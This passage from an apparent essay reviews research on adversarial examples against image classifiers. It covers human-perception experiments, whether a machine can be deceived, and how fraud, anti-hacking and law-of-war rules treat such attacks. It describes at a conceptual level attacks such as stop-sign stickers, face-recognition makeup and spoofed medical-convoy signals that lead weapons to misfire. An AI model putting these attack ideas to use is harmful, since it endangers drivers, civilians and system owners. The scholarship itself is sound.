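| Handwritten digits with up to 14% of pixels altered | The nine other digits | 11.1% | 16.0% |
| Photographs with a patch of noise over 2% of the picture | The machine's and a random one | 50% | 73.5% |
| 3D objects made by the method behind the "rifle" turtle | The machine's and a random one | 50% | 59.6% |

Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the share of people who agreed with the machine more often than chance, which was close to 90 per cent in several experiments. With 48 pictures and 48 labels, random guessing gives one match on average, so two matches were enough to count someone as agreeing. They also counted half of the people with exactly one match. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45 per cent of people guessing at random would count as agreeing by this method. None of the 335 people who chose among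 48 labels matched the machine on half of the pictures.

How often people agree with the classifier also depends on the wrong answers they are offered. AlexNet labelled one pattern, a fluorescent orange curve, "volcano". That label is easy to guess among random alternatives, but Dujmović and colleagues offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", which also fit an orange curve. Across ten such patterns, with four labels each, people agreed with AlexNet 28.5 per cent of the time when the alternatives were competing labels like these and 49.8 per cent when they were random, where chance is 25 per cent. AlexNet had chosen its labels with over 99 per cent confidence from a list of 1,000 that included all the competing ones. People seem to have guessed sensibly, using colour and rough shape to rule out answers, which doesn't require them to see a volcano.

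Dujmović and colleagues also made new patterns that look like television static, and people matched these to labels no better than chance. Even with 20 patterns chosen because they fooled at least nine of ten networks, people given competing labels chose the networks' answer slightly less often than chance. These results support Goodfellow's view, at least for pictures built from scratch.

Both teams expect people to see no gibbon in the panda, but they disagree about the reason. Zhou and Firestone suggest that the eye and the monitor cannot resolve such fine changes, so people's failure to see the gibbon is weak evidence about how they recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the same program produced some patterns that people could guess and others that they couldn't, and that some attacks change an object's colour or pose, which anyone can see. The limits of eyesight plainly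 explain the panda case, but they do not explain attacks with visible changes that leave people's answers the same, such as the stickers on the stop sign.

Even if people guessed the classifier's label every time, that would not show that the pictures had misled them. A cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. Zhou and Firestone point out that a classifier cannot mark this difference because it must pick the best-fitting label, and the people they tested had to do the same.

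### Small pushes towards a wrong answer

Elsayed and colleagues asked people what they saw, not what a machine would say. They blurred the input roughly as the eye does, then computed perturbations that misled ten networks at once. Each pixel value changed by 32 levels, enough for people to notice. The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by flashes of random black and white patterns, and pressed one of two buttons, such as "cat" or "dog". The researchers hoped that such short exposures would leave the brain too little time for feedback between its visual areas, making it work more like a network that passes signals in only one direction.

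The perturbation could have reduced people's accuracy simply by spoiling the picture. As a control, the researchers turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it. The upright perturbation fooled two test networks between 57 and 89 per cent of the time, while the inverted one changed their answers on fewer than 1.5 per cent of images. People's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher with the upright perturbation than with the inverted one (95 per cent confidence interval).

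In another condition, both available answers were wrong. People might see an aeroplane altered by 40 levels towards "dog" and have to choose between "cat" and "dog". They chose the target more than half of the time in all three groups of pictures (pets, vegetables, and spiders and snakes). This is better evidence that the perturbation carries some information about the target, since merely degrading the picture would not favour either answer. But it shows only that people leaned towards the target, because they could not answer "aeroplane".

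Elsayed and colleagues concluded that they had fooled people in a hurry but not people with time to look. But a follow-up by an overlapping team, *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), reports that 50 people with unlimited time still made more mistakes about cats and dogs with the upright perturbation, 13.5 per cent against 8.9. That gap is about as large as the one for flashed pictures. The team accepts that the upright perturbation may cover up details that people need to tell the animals apart, which would explain part of the original effect too. The reason for using flashes is also in doubt, because *Behavioral differences between humans and machines arise early in visual processing* (Klein, Brendel and Wichmann, 2026) places the differences between people and networks before feedback has had much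 time to act.

The follow-up's main experiments therefore dropped the flashes and used changes of 2, 4, 8 or 16 levels. Participants saw two altered versions of one photograph side by side for as long as they liked, and chose the one that looked more like, say, a cat. Nearly 400 people took part in each of three experiments, which differed in the comparison:

- One version pushed networks towards the picture's true label and the other pushed them away from it.
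- One version pushed networks towards a wrong label and the other had the same perturbation flipped left to right.
- The two versions pushed networks towards two different wrong labels, and the researchers asked about each label in turn.

The last comparison is the most convincing. If people had merely preferred the sharper or less distorted picture, they would have given the same answer to both questions, but their answers differed. Averaged over all four sizes of change, people chose the version that networks favoured about 4 percentage points more often than chance in the first experiment and about 6 points more often in the other two.

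In the last experiment, when the changes were only 2 levels, people agreed with the networks 52 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. A network that was not used to make the perturbations agreed 85.3 per cent of the time. One way to read these figures is that the perturbation determined about 4 in every 100 of people's choices and about 71 in every 100 of the network's, and the rest were guesses.

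Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the effect to subtle statistical patterns in natural images that both people and networks pick up. Perturbations from vision transformers had a stronger effect than those from convolutional networks, and tended to follow the edges of objects. This fits the idea that some perturbations contain real features of the target, and it counts against Goodfellow's claim that the brain is completely unaffected. But participants made few errors when asked what a single altered picture showed, even at 16 levels.

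In their own summary for general readers, *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, Elsayed and Mozer (2024) carefully use "trick" for machines and "influence" for people. Both research papers raise the possibility that someone could alter a politician's photograph to make the person look more or less trustworthy. Neither tested this, and a 2-point shift in which of two near-identical pictures people think looks more like a cat is far from showing that altered photographs can change votes.

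*SCOOTER* collected more than 30,000 ratings and found that people easily tell authentic pictures from ones altered by attacks with no numerical limit on the size of the change, including attacks that their designers had called imperceptible. Noticing an alteration is different from being swayed by it, though, because someone can spot the alteration and still name the object correctly.

### Pictures that people call something else

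Perturbations from an adversarially trained network have much larger effects on people. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, showed participants one altered picture at a time for 200 milliseconds and offered nine answers, all animals. The Euclidean size of the change was at most 30, while two ordinary photographs typically differ by 130. Random noise of that size doesn't stop people recognising objects.

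| Source of the change (size 30) | People who no longer gave the original label | People who gave the chosen target |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained network | About 90% | About 60% |
| Ordinary network | Few | No more than without a change |
| Blending in a photograph of the target | Not reported | No more than without a change |

Guessing at random would pick the target 11 per cent of the time. Adversarial training may stop a network from relying on fragile patterns, so that an attack on it has to change features that people also use. That would explain the contrast between the two networks. The ordinary network's result need not conflict with that of Veerabadran and colleagues, because their side-by-side comparisons could detect a bias far too weak to change what people call a single picture.

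Gaziv and colleagues describe the changes as small, and they are small compared with the distance between photographs. But a size of 30 spread over 150,528 pixel values is a typical change of about 20 levels out of 255, more than ten times the average change that Szegedy and colleagues needed to fool AlexNet. The search can also concentrate the change where it has the most effect, for instance by drawing a faint beak.

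Most of these people passed over the right answer when it was on the screen, so they did more than lean towards one of two wrong answers. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference, so haste does not explain their choices. It is less clear whether they made a mistake. Elsayed and colleagues asked of their own work whether they had fooled people or had changed what the picture really showed. They answered that people with time to look still gave the original label. Gaziv and colleagues cannot say the same, because nobody in their experiment had a long look. If a photograph of a dog has been changed so much that most people call it a bird, then "bird" may be correct, since human labels are the usual standard. When the researchers started from pure noise, 70 per cent of answers matched the target, and those images had no original animal to misidentify.

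The same technique can help people classify images correctly. *L-WISE* (2024) used an adversarially trained network to strengthen the features of the true category in the pictures people learned from, and to put the easier pictures first. People who learned this way did better on unaltered test pictures and finished training sooner.

Robust networks do not necessarily categorize pictures as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, used an image generator to search for pictures that two robust networks confidently label differently. Ten people judged each of the 1,008 pictures, choosing between the two labels. The four networks matched a participant's answer between 48.6 and 51.3 per cent of the time, while the majority answer of the other participants matched it at least 85 per cent of the time.

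Those first figures sound worse than they are. The two networks always disagreed, so every answer matched exactly one of them, and the four networks had to average 50 per cent. The experiment could show only whether any network matched people better than the others did, and none did. A fairer measure comes from 17 other robust networks, which agreed with individual people on the same pictures 67.3 per cent of the time, compared with 81.3 per cent between one person and another. Reznik and colleagues reconcile this with the earlier results by arguing that robust networks share some of people's sensitivities but not their category boundaries. Adversarial training constrains a network only on images close to its training photographs, which these pictures were not.

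People also disagree with each other about some images. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) generated digits that lie between two labels for a network, such as 3 and 5, and collected 123,000 answers from 246 people. People's answers vary widely on the resulting set of pictures. Neither a person nor a classifier can be clearly wrong about such a picture.

A classifier can also label an image correctly when people cannot, for reasons that no person would recognise. Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, changed CIFAR-10 pictures so much that they looked like coloured noise, but the attacked network still labelled them correctly with nearly full confidence. The accuracy of a second network, used as a stand-in for human viewers, fell to 48.5 per cent. A human pilot agreed with this result, but it had only five participants, so it is weak support.

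Researchers can compute the input gradient of a network but not of a brain, so all of these experiments tested people only with perturbations designed for something other than a brain. Reznik and colleagues note that individual people may have adversarial examples of their own that nobody knows how to find. Goodfellow's argument therefore shows at most that people don't share the machines' weaknesses, not that people have none.

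### Illusions without a deceiver

Elsayed and colleagues called their images "a new class of illusions" common to networks and the brain. Even if this is right, and future experiments find much stronger effects, it would not follow that the images deceive people, because there are two ways an illusion can occur without deception.

An illusion can occur without a deceiver, as when a straight stick looks bent where it enters water. It can also outlast the false belief. In the Müller-Lyer figure, arrowheads at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, even to someone who has just measured them. That person still misperceives the lines but correctly believes they are equal, so on the traditional definition of deception, nothing is deceiving them.

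The experiments mostly measured people's choices, which don't establish what they believed. Someone who has to call an aeroplane a cat or a dog need not believe it is either. The best candidate for deception is a spider image from Elsayed and colleagues' experiment, which people often reported as a snake when they saw it only briefly. The researchers intended the error, and some participants may have believed for a moment that they saw a snake, while others may have been guessing. Response times don't show which happened. People tended to answer more slowly when a perturbation worked against a correct answer, which suggests doubt, but when both available answers were wrong, the bias was clearest in their quick replies.

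The comparison with illusions suggests that a classifier's wrong label can resemble a mistaken appearance, which is a weaker claim than that the classifier is deceived. An appearance is how things look before anyone decides whether to trust it. A person who knows that the arrowheads make equal lines look unequal can overrule the appearance. GoogLeNet has no further process that could overrule the label "gibbon", and whether that makes its output more or less like a belief is part of the dispute over whether a classifier can be deceived.

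Even if people were immune to these images, that would not show that fooling a classifier isn't deception, because a disguise only has to work on its target. The bolas spider's scent, for example, only has to fool the moths it hunts.

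## What the law says about deceiving a machine

A disguise that fools only a machine can still cost people money or get them hurt, so courts and legislatures have had to decide how rules against deception apply when the target has no mind. Usually they have either punished the conduct under a rule that doesn't require deception or treated the machine's response as that of the company using it. They have not tried to show that machines have beliefs. Lawyers now disagree about whether the law of war can take either approach.

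### From deception to false representation

In 1903 an English judge, Mr Justice Buckley, defined deceiving as inducing a man to believe something the deceiver knows to be false. The Theft Act 1968 relied on much the same idea. It replaced "false pretence" with "deception", which shifted attention from what the offender did to the effect on the victim's mind.

Lawyers have cited *Davies v Flackett* (1973) for the rule that nobody can deceive a machine because a machine has no mind, though the rule may not hold for the Theft Acts. In *Holmes v Governor of Brixton Prison and Another* (2004), a prisoner awaiting extradition to Germany tried to rely on this rule. He was suspected of misusing other people's passwords, and he argued that this was deceiving a machine. The judges said that *Davies v Flackett* was no authority for the rule, and that in any case the scheme had also deceived people.

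A defence lawyer's article, *The Fraud Act 2006: Has It Had Any Impact?*, nevertheless cites *Holmes* as authority that a machine cannot be deceived. The two accounts are compatible if the judges accepted this view but thought the earlier case had not established it. The British government did accept it. Baroness Scotland (2004), announcing plans to reform the law, wrote that a machine "has no mind and so cannot be 'deceived'". The offence of obtaining services by deception therefore did not cover someone who gave false details to a website to get data it charged for.

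The focus on the victim's mind also caused trouble when the victim was a person. A shop assistant who accepts a stolen credit card may not care whether the customer has the right to use it, because the card company will pay the shop anyway. The House of Lords held that courts could infer a deception, since an honest merchant would not want to help defraud the card company. Defence lawyers then questioned shop assistants to show that they had given the matter no thought. One of these lawyers admits in the article to having used this tactic. If it worked, the law treated the assistant as not deceived, just as it would a ticket machine, even though the assistant could have formed a false belief.

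The Fraud Act 2006 repealed the deception offences and created a general offence of fraud. Under section 2, a person commits fraud by dishonestly making a false representation, intending to make a gain or to cause someone a loss or a risk of loss. A statement counts as false if it is untrue or misleading and the speaker is aware of this, or aware that it could be so. Under section 2(5), a representation may count as made if someone submits it to "any system or device designed to receive, convey or respond to communications".

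That subsection covers only the making of the false statement, not whether the device believes it, and the rest of section 2 doesn't require anyone to believe it. The government's *Fraud Act 2006 Explanatory Notes* call it "immaterial" whether a merchant who accepts a misused card is deceived. Their example of a representation to a machine is a number typed into a chip-and-PIN terminal. Parliament thus treated the merchant and the terminal alike by not requiring either to be deceived.

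According to the notes, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, had considered section 2(5) unnecessary, although it was unclear whether anyone could make a representation to a machine. The government included the subsection in general terms because it saw no good reason to treat software differently from a postal system, which can also carry a false statement that no human reads.

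### A separate offence for computers

Germany solved the same problem in 1986 by adding the offence of computer fraud, section 263a of its criminal code. Ordinary fraud under section 263 requires the offender to cause or maintain a mistake in someone's mind, but section 263a has no such requirement. It covers a person who seeks an unlawful financial benefit and causes someone a financial loss by influencing the result of data processing. The offender can do this with a wrongly designed program, incorrect or incomplete data, the unauthorised use of data, or other unauthorised influence.

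In England, the Law Commission considered a similar choice before the Fraud Act. Its consultation paper *Criminal Law Conspiracy to Defraud* lists two ways to deal with the deception of machines: extending the existing deception offences or creating a separate one.

| | Obtaining property by deception (Theft Act 1968) | False representation (Fraud Act 2006) | Computer fraud (Germany) |
|---|---|---|---|
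| What the offender does | Deceives someone | Makes a false representation to a person or device | Influences the result of data processing |
| Must anyone hold a false belief? | Yes | No | No |
| Must the scheme succeed? | Yes, the offender must obtain property | No, the intention is enough | Yes, someone must lose money or property |

The two modern offences would treat adversarial examples differently. The English offence fits the man who wore wigs to get past ID.me's face check well, because he was in effect stating that he was the person on the driving licence. It would apply even if the software had rejected him. But suppose a mortgage applicant raises her score by making an irrelevant change to her social media accounts, as in the variation on Cappelen and Dever's fictional bank. An English prosecutor would have to identify what the change represented and show that it was untrue or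 misleading. The German offence would avoid that problem because it requires only that she influenced the processing by one of the listed means, though a court would still have to decide whether her influence was unauthorised.

Neither offence covers the panda image, since nobody sought a gain or caused a loss. The stop sign is harder to classify under English law. A road sign is a communication, and a car's sign reader is built to respond to it, but the attacker would have to intend a gain or loss of money or property, not just an injury.

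In the United States, the question seems to have come up less often. *Defrauding a machine* (2007), a post on the computer crime blog CYB3RCRIM3, reports a search that found no American case on whether anyone can defraud a machine. It suggests this is because many American statutes make it a crime to use a computer or the mail to carry out a "scheme or artifice to defraud". The crime is complete once the offender uses either for that purpose, so a prosecutor need not show that the lie worked on anyone. A person suing for fraud would probably still have to show that someone was defrauded.

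### Lying to a company through its computer

In a 2007 civil case, an English court came closest to saying that a machine can be deceived. Out-Law News' *Telling lies to a computer is still lying, rules High Court* reports that a company called FleetPro ran a scheme giving members of an airline pilots' association discounts on new Renaults. FleetPro placed 217 orders in ten months, but only three were for eligible buyers. Its director, Russell Thoms, had passed the other discounts to brokers, who resold the cars to the public.

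Thoms emailed each order with the scheme's code. An assistant typed the code into the computer system, and nobody at Renault UK then considered whether the buyer was a pilot. Thoms's lawyers argued that there was no fraud, because no human had received the false statement.

Judge Richard Seymour disagreed. He held that someone can make a fraudulent misrepresentation to a machine acting for the claimant if the machine is set up to process the false information differently from the correct information. This resembles Ward and colleagues' second test for belief, whether an agent would have acted differently had it known the truth. But the judge used his test to decide whether Thoms had misled Renault UK, not whether the computer believed anything. He said that "a misrepresentation was made to the Importer", meaning Renault UK, when its computer received the false code.

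The company also didn't need to show that an employee held a false belief. The judge found that two of Renault UK's staff either knew how FleetPro was getting its sales or had deliberately ignored it. He relied on a 1914 ruling that it is no defence to deceit that the victim's agent knew the truth. In law, a company can therefore rely on a lie when its computer acts on it, even if some of its staff know the truth.

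Renault UK still lost. It claimed almost £700,000 in losses, but it had made a profit on every car, and most of the cars would never have been built without the orders. The ruling about machines therefore did not affect the result, so it is a weaker precedent than its clear wording suggests.

### Is tricking a robot hacking?

Someone who alters a stop sign may not want money, so anti-hacking law might seem to fit better than fraud law. In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018), Calo, Evtimov and colleagues examined whether the main US anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, covers such attacks. Three of them had also worked on the stop-sign stickers.

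One part of the Act prohibits accessing a protected computer without authorisation, or exceeding the access one has. Another prohibits knowingly causing the transmission of "a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally damaging a protected computer without authorisation. Neither part mentions deceiving the computer. "Protected" covers almost any computer connected with interstate commerce, and one court has included mobile phones.

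In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, an engineer at a driverless-car company finds a way to alter a stop sign so that the car accelerates. The founder takes the company's cars off the road, then defaces stop signs near a competitor's plant. One of the competitor's cars misses a sign and hits another vehicle, injuring someone.

The argument for applying the Act is that the founder caused the sign to transmit information to the car, which endangered the public. In *United States v. Mitra*, a court applied the Act to a man who jammed a police and emergency dispatch system with a radio signal, although he had not broken into anything. The Act would almost certainly apply if the founder had caused the same crash by breaking into the car's software.

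But the founder bypassed no security, and Calo and colleagues think it a stretch to treat a small change to a visible object as a transmission comparable to flooding a website with traffic. They compare the founder's case to *United States v. Kane*, in which a gambler found that pressing a video poker machine's buttons in a certain order made it declare him the winner. The court accepted that the machine was a protected computer but did not find him liable, because he had not bypassed any security measure. The decision is unpublished, so it has limited weight.

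Calo and colleagues also doubt that the founder damaged the detector. The Act defines damage as an impairment to the integrity or availability of data, a program, a system or information. The stickers don't change the detector's program or weights. A prosecutor could reply that the car now holds wrong information about the road, but that reading of damage would be very broad, because every misleading object in front of a camera would then damage a computer.

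In their second case, a shoplifter wears makeup that makes a shop's face-recognition system mistake her for someone else, although she still looks like herself to staff and customers. If the altered sign transmits information to the car, then her face does the same to the camera. The founder had no right to alter the sign, whereas the shoplifter may wear any makeup she likes, and the harm she causes is financial rather than physical. Calo and colleagues nevertheless find the two cases closely analogous under the Act.

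A ruling against the founder could therefore apply to people who have stolen nothing. For some government computers, the Act doesn't require proof of the usual minimum harm, so wearing such makeup to avoid recognition by airport security cameras might be an offence. The Act also covers attempts, which raises the question of whether someone who defaces a stop sign attempts to attack every passing car, including those with human drivers.

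Calo and colleagues conclude that the law is unclear and recommend that Congress narrow it and exempt research on how well AI systems withstand attack. They would also encourage companies to make systems harder to trick, perhaps by having the Federal Trade Commission act against products that are too easy to fool. The founder has probably committed other crimes, such as vandalism, so a court could punish the sabotage without deciding whether it was hacking.

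### After *Van Buren*

Three years later, in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the part of the Act that concerns access. The ABA Journal's *Supreme Court takes a byte out of computer crime law* recounts that a Georgia police officer had run a licence-plate search on his department's computer in return for money. The court held, by six votes to three, that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database even though his purpose was improper. Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA* quotes the majority's test, "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", under which a person either can or cannot enter a given part of a system.

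By this reasoning, someone who shows a picture to a camera on a public road has not passed through a closed gate, whatever the motive. In 2022 a federal appeals court reasoned similarly about public web pages, which have no gate. This reasoning helps the shoplifter and the founder against any charge based on access.

The Supreme Court's ruling in *Van Buren* doesn't settle the stop-sign case. Proskauer's *Supreme Court Ends Long-Running Circuit Split over CFAA "Exceeds Authorized Access" Issue* (2021) explains that the ruling interpreted section 1030(a)(2), which covers obtaining information. The case against the founder rests on section 1030(a)(5)(A), which covers damage caused without authorisation, and a competitor would not authorise anyone to make its cars crash. A court would still have to decide whether the altered sign was a transmission and whether a wrong reading counts as damage.

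Researchers have gained more. A paper on the legal risks of attacking commercial machine-learning systems had predicted a narrow ruling and argued that it would improve security in the long run (abstract published in Schneier, 2020, *Adversarial Machine Learning and the CFAA*). In May 2022 the US Justice Department also adopted a policy of not prosecuting good-faith security research under the Act. This partly provides the exemption that Calo and colleagues wanted, but it binds only federal prosecutors, so a company can still sue.

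English computer-misuse law can cover false inputs more directly. LCCSA's *Yarimaka v Governor of HM Prison Brixton* (2002) summarises a ruling that making a computer record information as coming from one person when it came from another affects the reliability of that information under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. The ruling doesn't require the computer or anyone else to have been deceived.

### Ruses and perfidy

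Deceiving an enemy in war is often lawful. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys and misinformation. It prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by perfidy, which means inviting the adversary to trust that the law of war protects someone, with the intent to betray that trust. Soldiers who approach under a flag of truce and then attack break this rule. Camouflage is allowed because it hides soldiers without claiming legal protection for them.

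An adversarial pattern could resemble either a lawful ruse or perfidy. A patch that stops a weapon's software from detecting a soldier works like camouflage, which is a lawful ruse. A pattern that makes the software label the soldier as Red Cross staff makes the soldier appear legally protected from attack, and the soldier could then exploit that apparent protection to attack.

Article 37 refers to leading an adversary "to believe" something. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an influential but unofficial guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, records a disagreement among its experts about whether this requires a human target. They considered an attacker who sends malicious software to an enemy's pacemaker, which accepts it as an ordinary update from a civilian manufacturer. Most thought that killing the wearer this way would break the rule, but others thought it would not, because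 confidence presupposes human involvement.

In *Perfidy in Cyberspace* (2020), Price, a US Marine Corps lawyer, sides with the minority. He argues that confidence means human trust, and that an "adversary" is a person or a group of people, since nobody can kill or injure an object in the legal sense. Both the US law under which military commissions try perfidy and the International Criminal Court's definition of the crime refer to the confidence or belief of "one or more persons". The pacemaker installed the update because it met certain conditions, without deciding that it had civilian status.

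Price also opposes changing the rule to cover machines. Most of cyberspace is civilian, so hidden military software nearly always looks like the civilian code around it, and he expects armies would ignore a ban on such disguise. He points out that the law lets armies use an enemy's passwords, because each side can be expected to guard and change its own. But the law generally forbids fighting in enemy uniform or under an enemy flag, because uniforms and flags don't work if they are kept secret or constantly changed.

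Price takes the main objection seriously. Suppose one pacemaker installs updates automatically and another first asks its owner to approve them on a phone. The same false update kills both owners, but on his reading only the second killing is perfidious, because only the second owner was deceived. Price first answers that the law often draws arbitrary lines, but he admits that this is "unsatisfying". He adds that both victims were lawful targets, and that killing the first does not make people trust each other's messages any less. This second answer works only if the rule's purpose is to protect trust between people, which is the point in dispute.

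### When the pattern is itself an attack

Someone can also use adversarial patterns to direct an enemy's weapons at other people. In *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, Kwik (2024) considers when the person who made the pattern, and not the weapon's owner, takes on the legal duties of an attacker. These include aiming only at lawful targets and not causing excessive harm to civilians.

In a later post for West Point's Lieber Institute, *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* (2024), Kwik imagines an army handing out copies of the "rifle" turtle at a market. The enemy's automatic sentry guns misclassify the shoppers as armed fighters and shoot dozens of them. Handing out plastic turtles is not violent in itself, but lawyers increasingly define an attack by its violent effects, and the army intended those effects. Kwik concludes that handing out the turtles was an attack on civilians, carried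 out through the enemy's guns.

His answer for other patterns depends on what their maker wants and can foresee.

| What the maker wants the enemy's weapon to do | Is the pattern an attack? |
|---|---|
| Fire on its owner's forces | Yes |
| Fire on civilians | Yes, and an unlawful one |
| Waste its shots on anything else | Yes, if the maker can foresee injury or damage |
| Fail to recognise the maker's soldiers | Probably not, unless seriously weakening the enemy's forces counts as an attack |
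| Make mistakes of any kind | It depends on how foreseeable the harm is |

The third case goes further than the *Oslo Manual* (2020), another set of rules written by experts. When someone interferes with a weapon and can foresee, but does not intend, that it will strike indiscriminately, the manual appears to leave the attacker's duties with the weapon's owner. Kwik would transfer them to the person who interfered, because even a careful owner may be unable to notice an adversarial pattern before the weapon fires. The owner would still have to monitor the system and guard against attacks it could foresee.

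Kwik's analysis doesn't depend on whether the sentry gun was deceived. He would reach the same conclusion if the army had taken control of the gun by hacking it.

### Reliance without belief

Perfidy is harder to separate from deception. In his 2024 article, Kwik preferred the view that Article 37 refers to a human adversary, because machines "are just executing their programming". He allowed that the case would be different if a human operator cancelled a strike after the system wrongly reported a protected person. In a post later that year, he left the question open and raised a difficulty about intent. Soldiers in adversarial sunglasses may know only that the enemy's tank ignores them, not whether it has labelled them "Red Cross" or failed to detect them.

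By June 2026 he was defending the opposite view with two other lawyers. *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (White, Kwik and Velenczei, 2026) describes a convoy of unmanned vehicles that broadcasts a medical convoy's codes. The enemy's software classifies it as medical and withholds fire, and the convoy then launches drones that kill people.

They accept that a fooled system "does not believe" and does not trust, but they argue that the law should define reliance by what the system does. A system that classifies an object as protected and therefore holds back an otherwise lawful attack has in effect relied on the signal. They would also count a carefully engineered input with no recognisable signal in it, such as noise that the software reads as a medical convoy. They look for intent in the people who design or direct the deceptive system, and leave aside tactics that a system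 discovers by itself.

Their best argument is that the more reliably a weapon spares whatever it classifies as protected, the easier it is for an enemy to exploit. If the law allowed this, armies would have reason to make their weapons ignore signs of protection, and real medical convoys would suffer. Price had foreseen a similar problem, in which soldiers wear stickers that a weapon classifies as a red cross but people do not. He proposed extending the separate ban on misusing protected emblems to cover images that only a machine would mistake for one. That ban applies whether or not the misuse deceives or harms anyone.

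White, Kwik and Velenczei treat the machine's restraint much as Judge Seymour treated the order in Renault's computer. The machine stands in for people, so the law can treat its response as theirs. This is a reasonable reading of a rule meant to protect people who rely on signs such as the red cross, but it is harder to apply to the definitions Price quotes, which require the belief or confidence of "one or more persons". A prosecutor could say that those persons are the commanders who trusted the system to recognise protected people, but would have to show that the attacker invited their confidence and not only the machine's response.

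Price's proposal avoids that difficulty but covers less. Civilians are protected without wearing any emblem, so an extended ban on misusing emblems would not cover a pattern that made a weapon label a soldier "civilian". Noise that exploits a single model is also like a stolen password in that the army that owns the model can retrain it, just as it can change a password. The functional reading of Article 37 does not settle whether an army should have to guard against such noise as it must guard its passwords.
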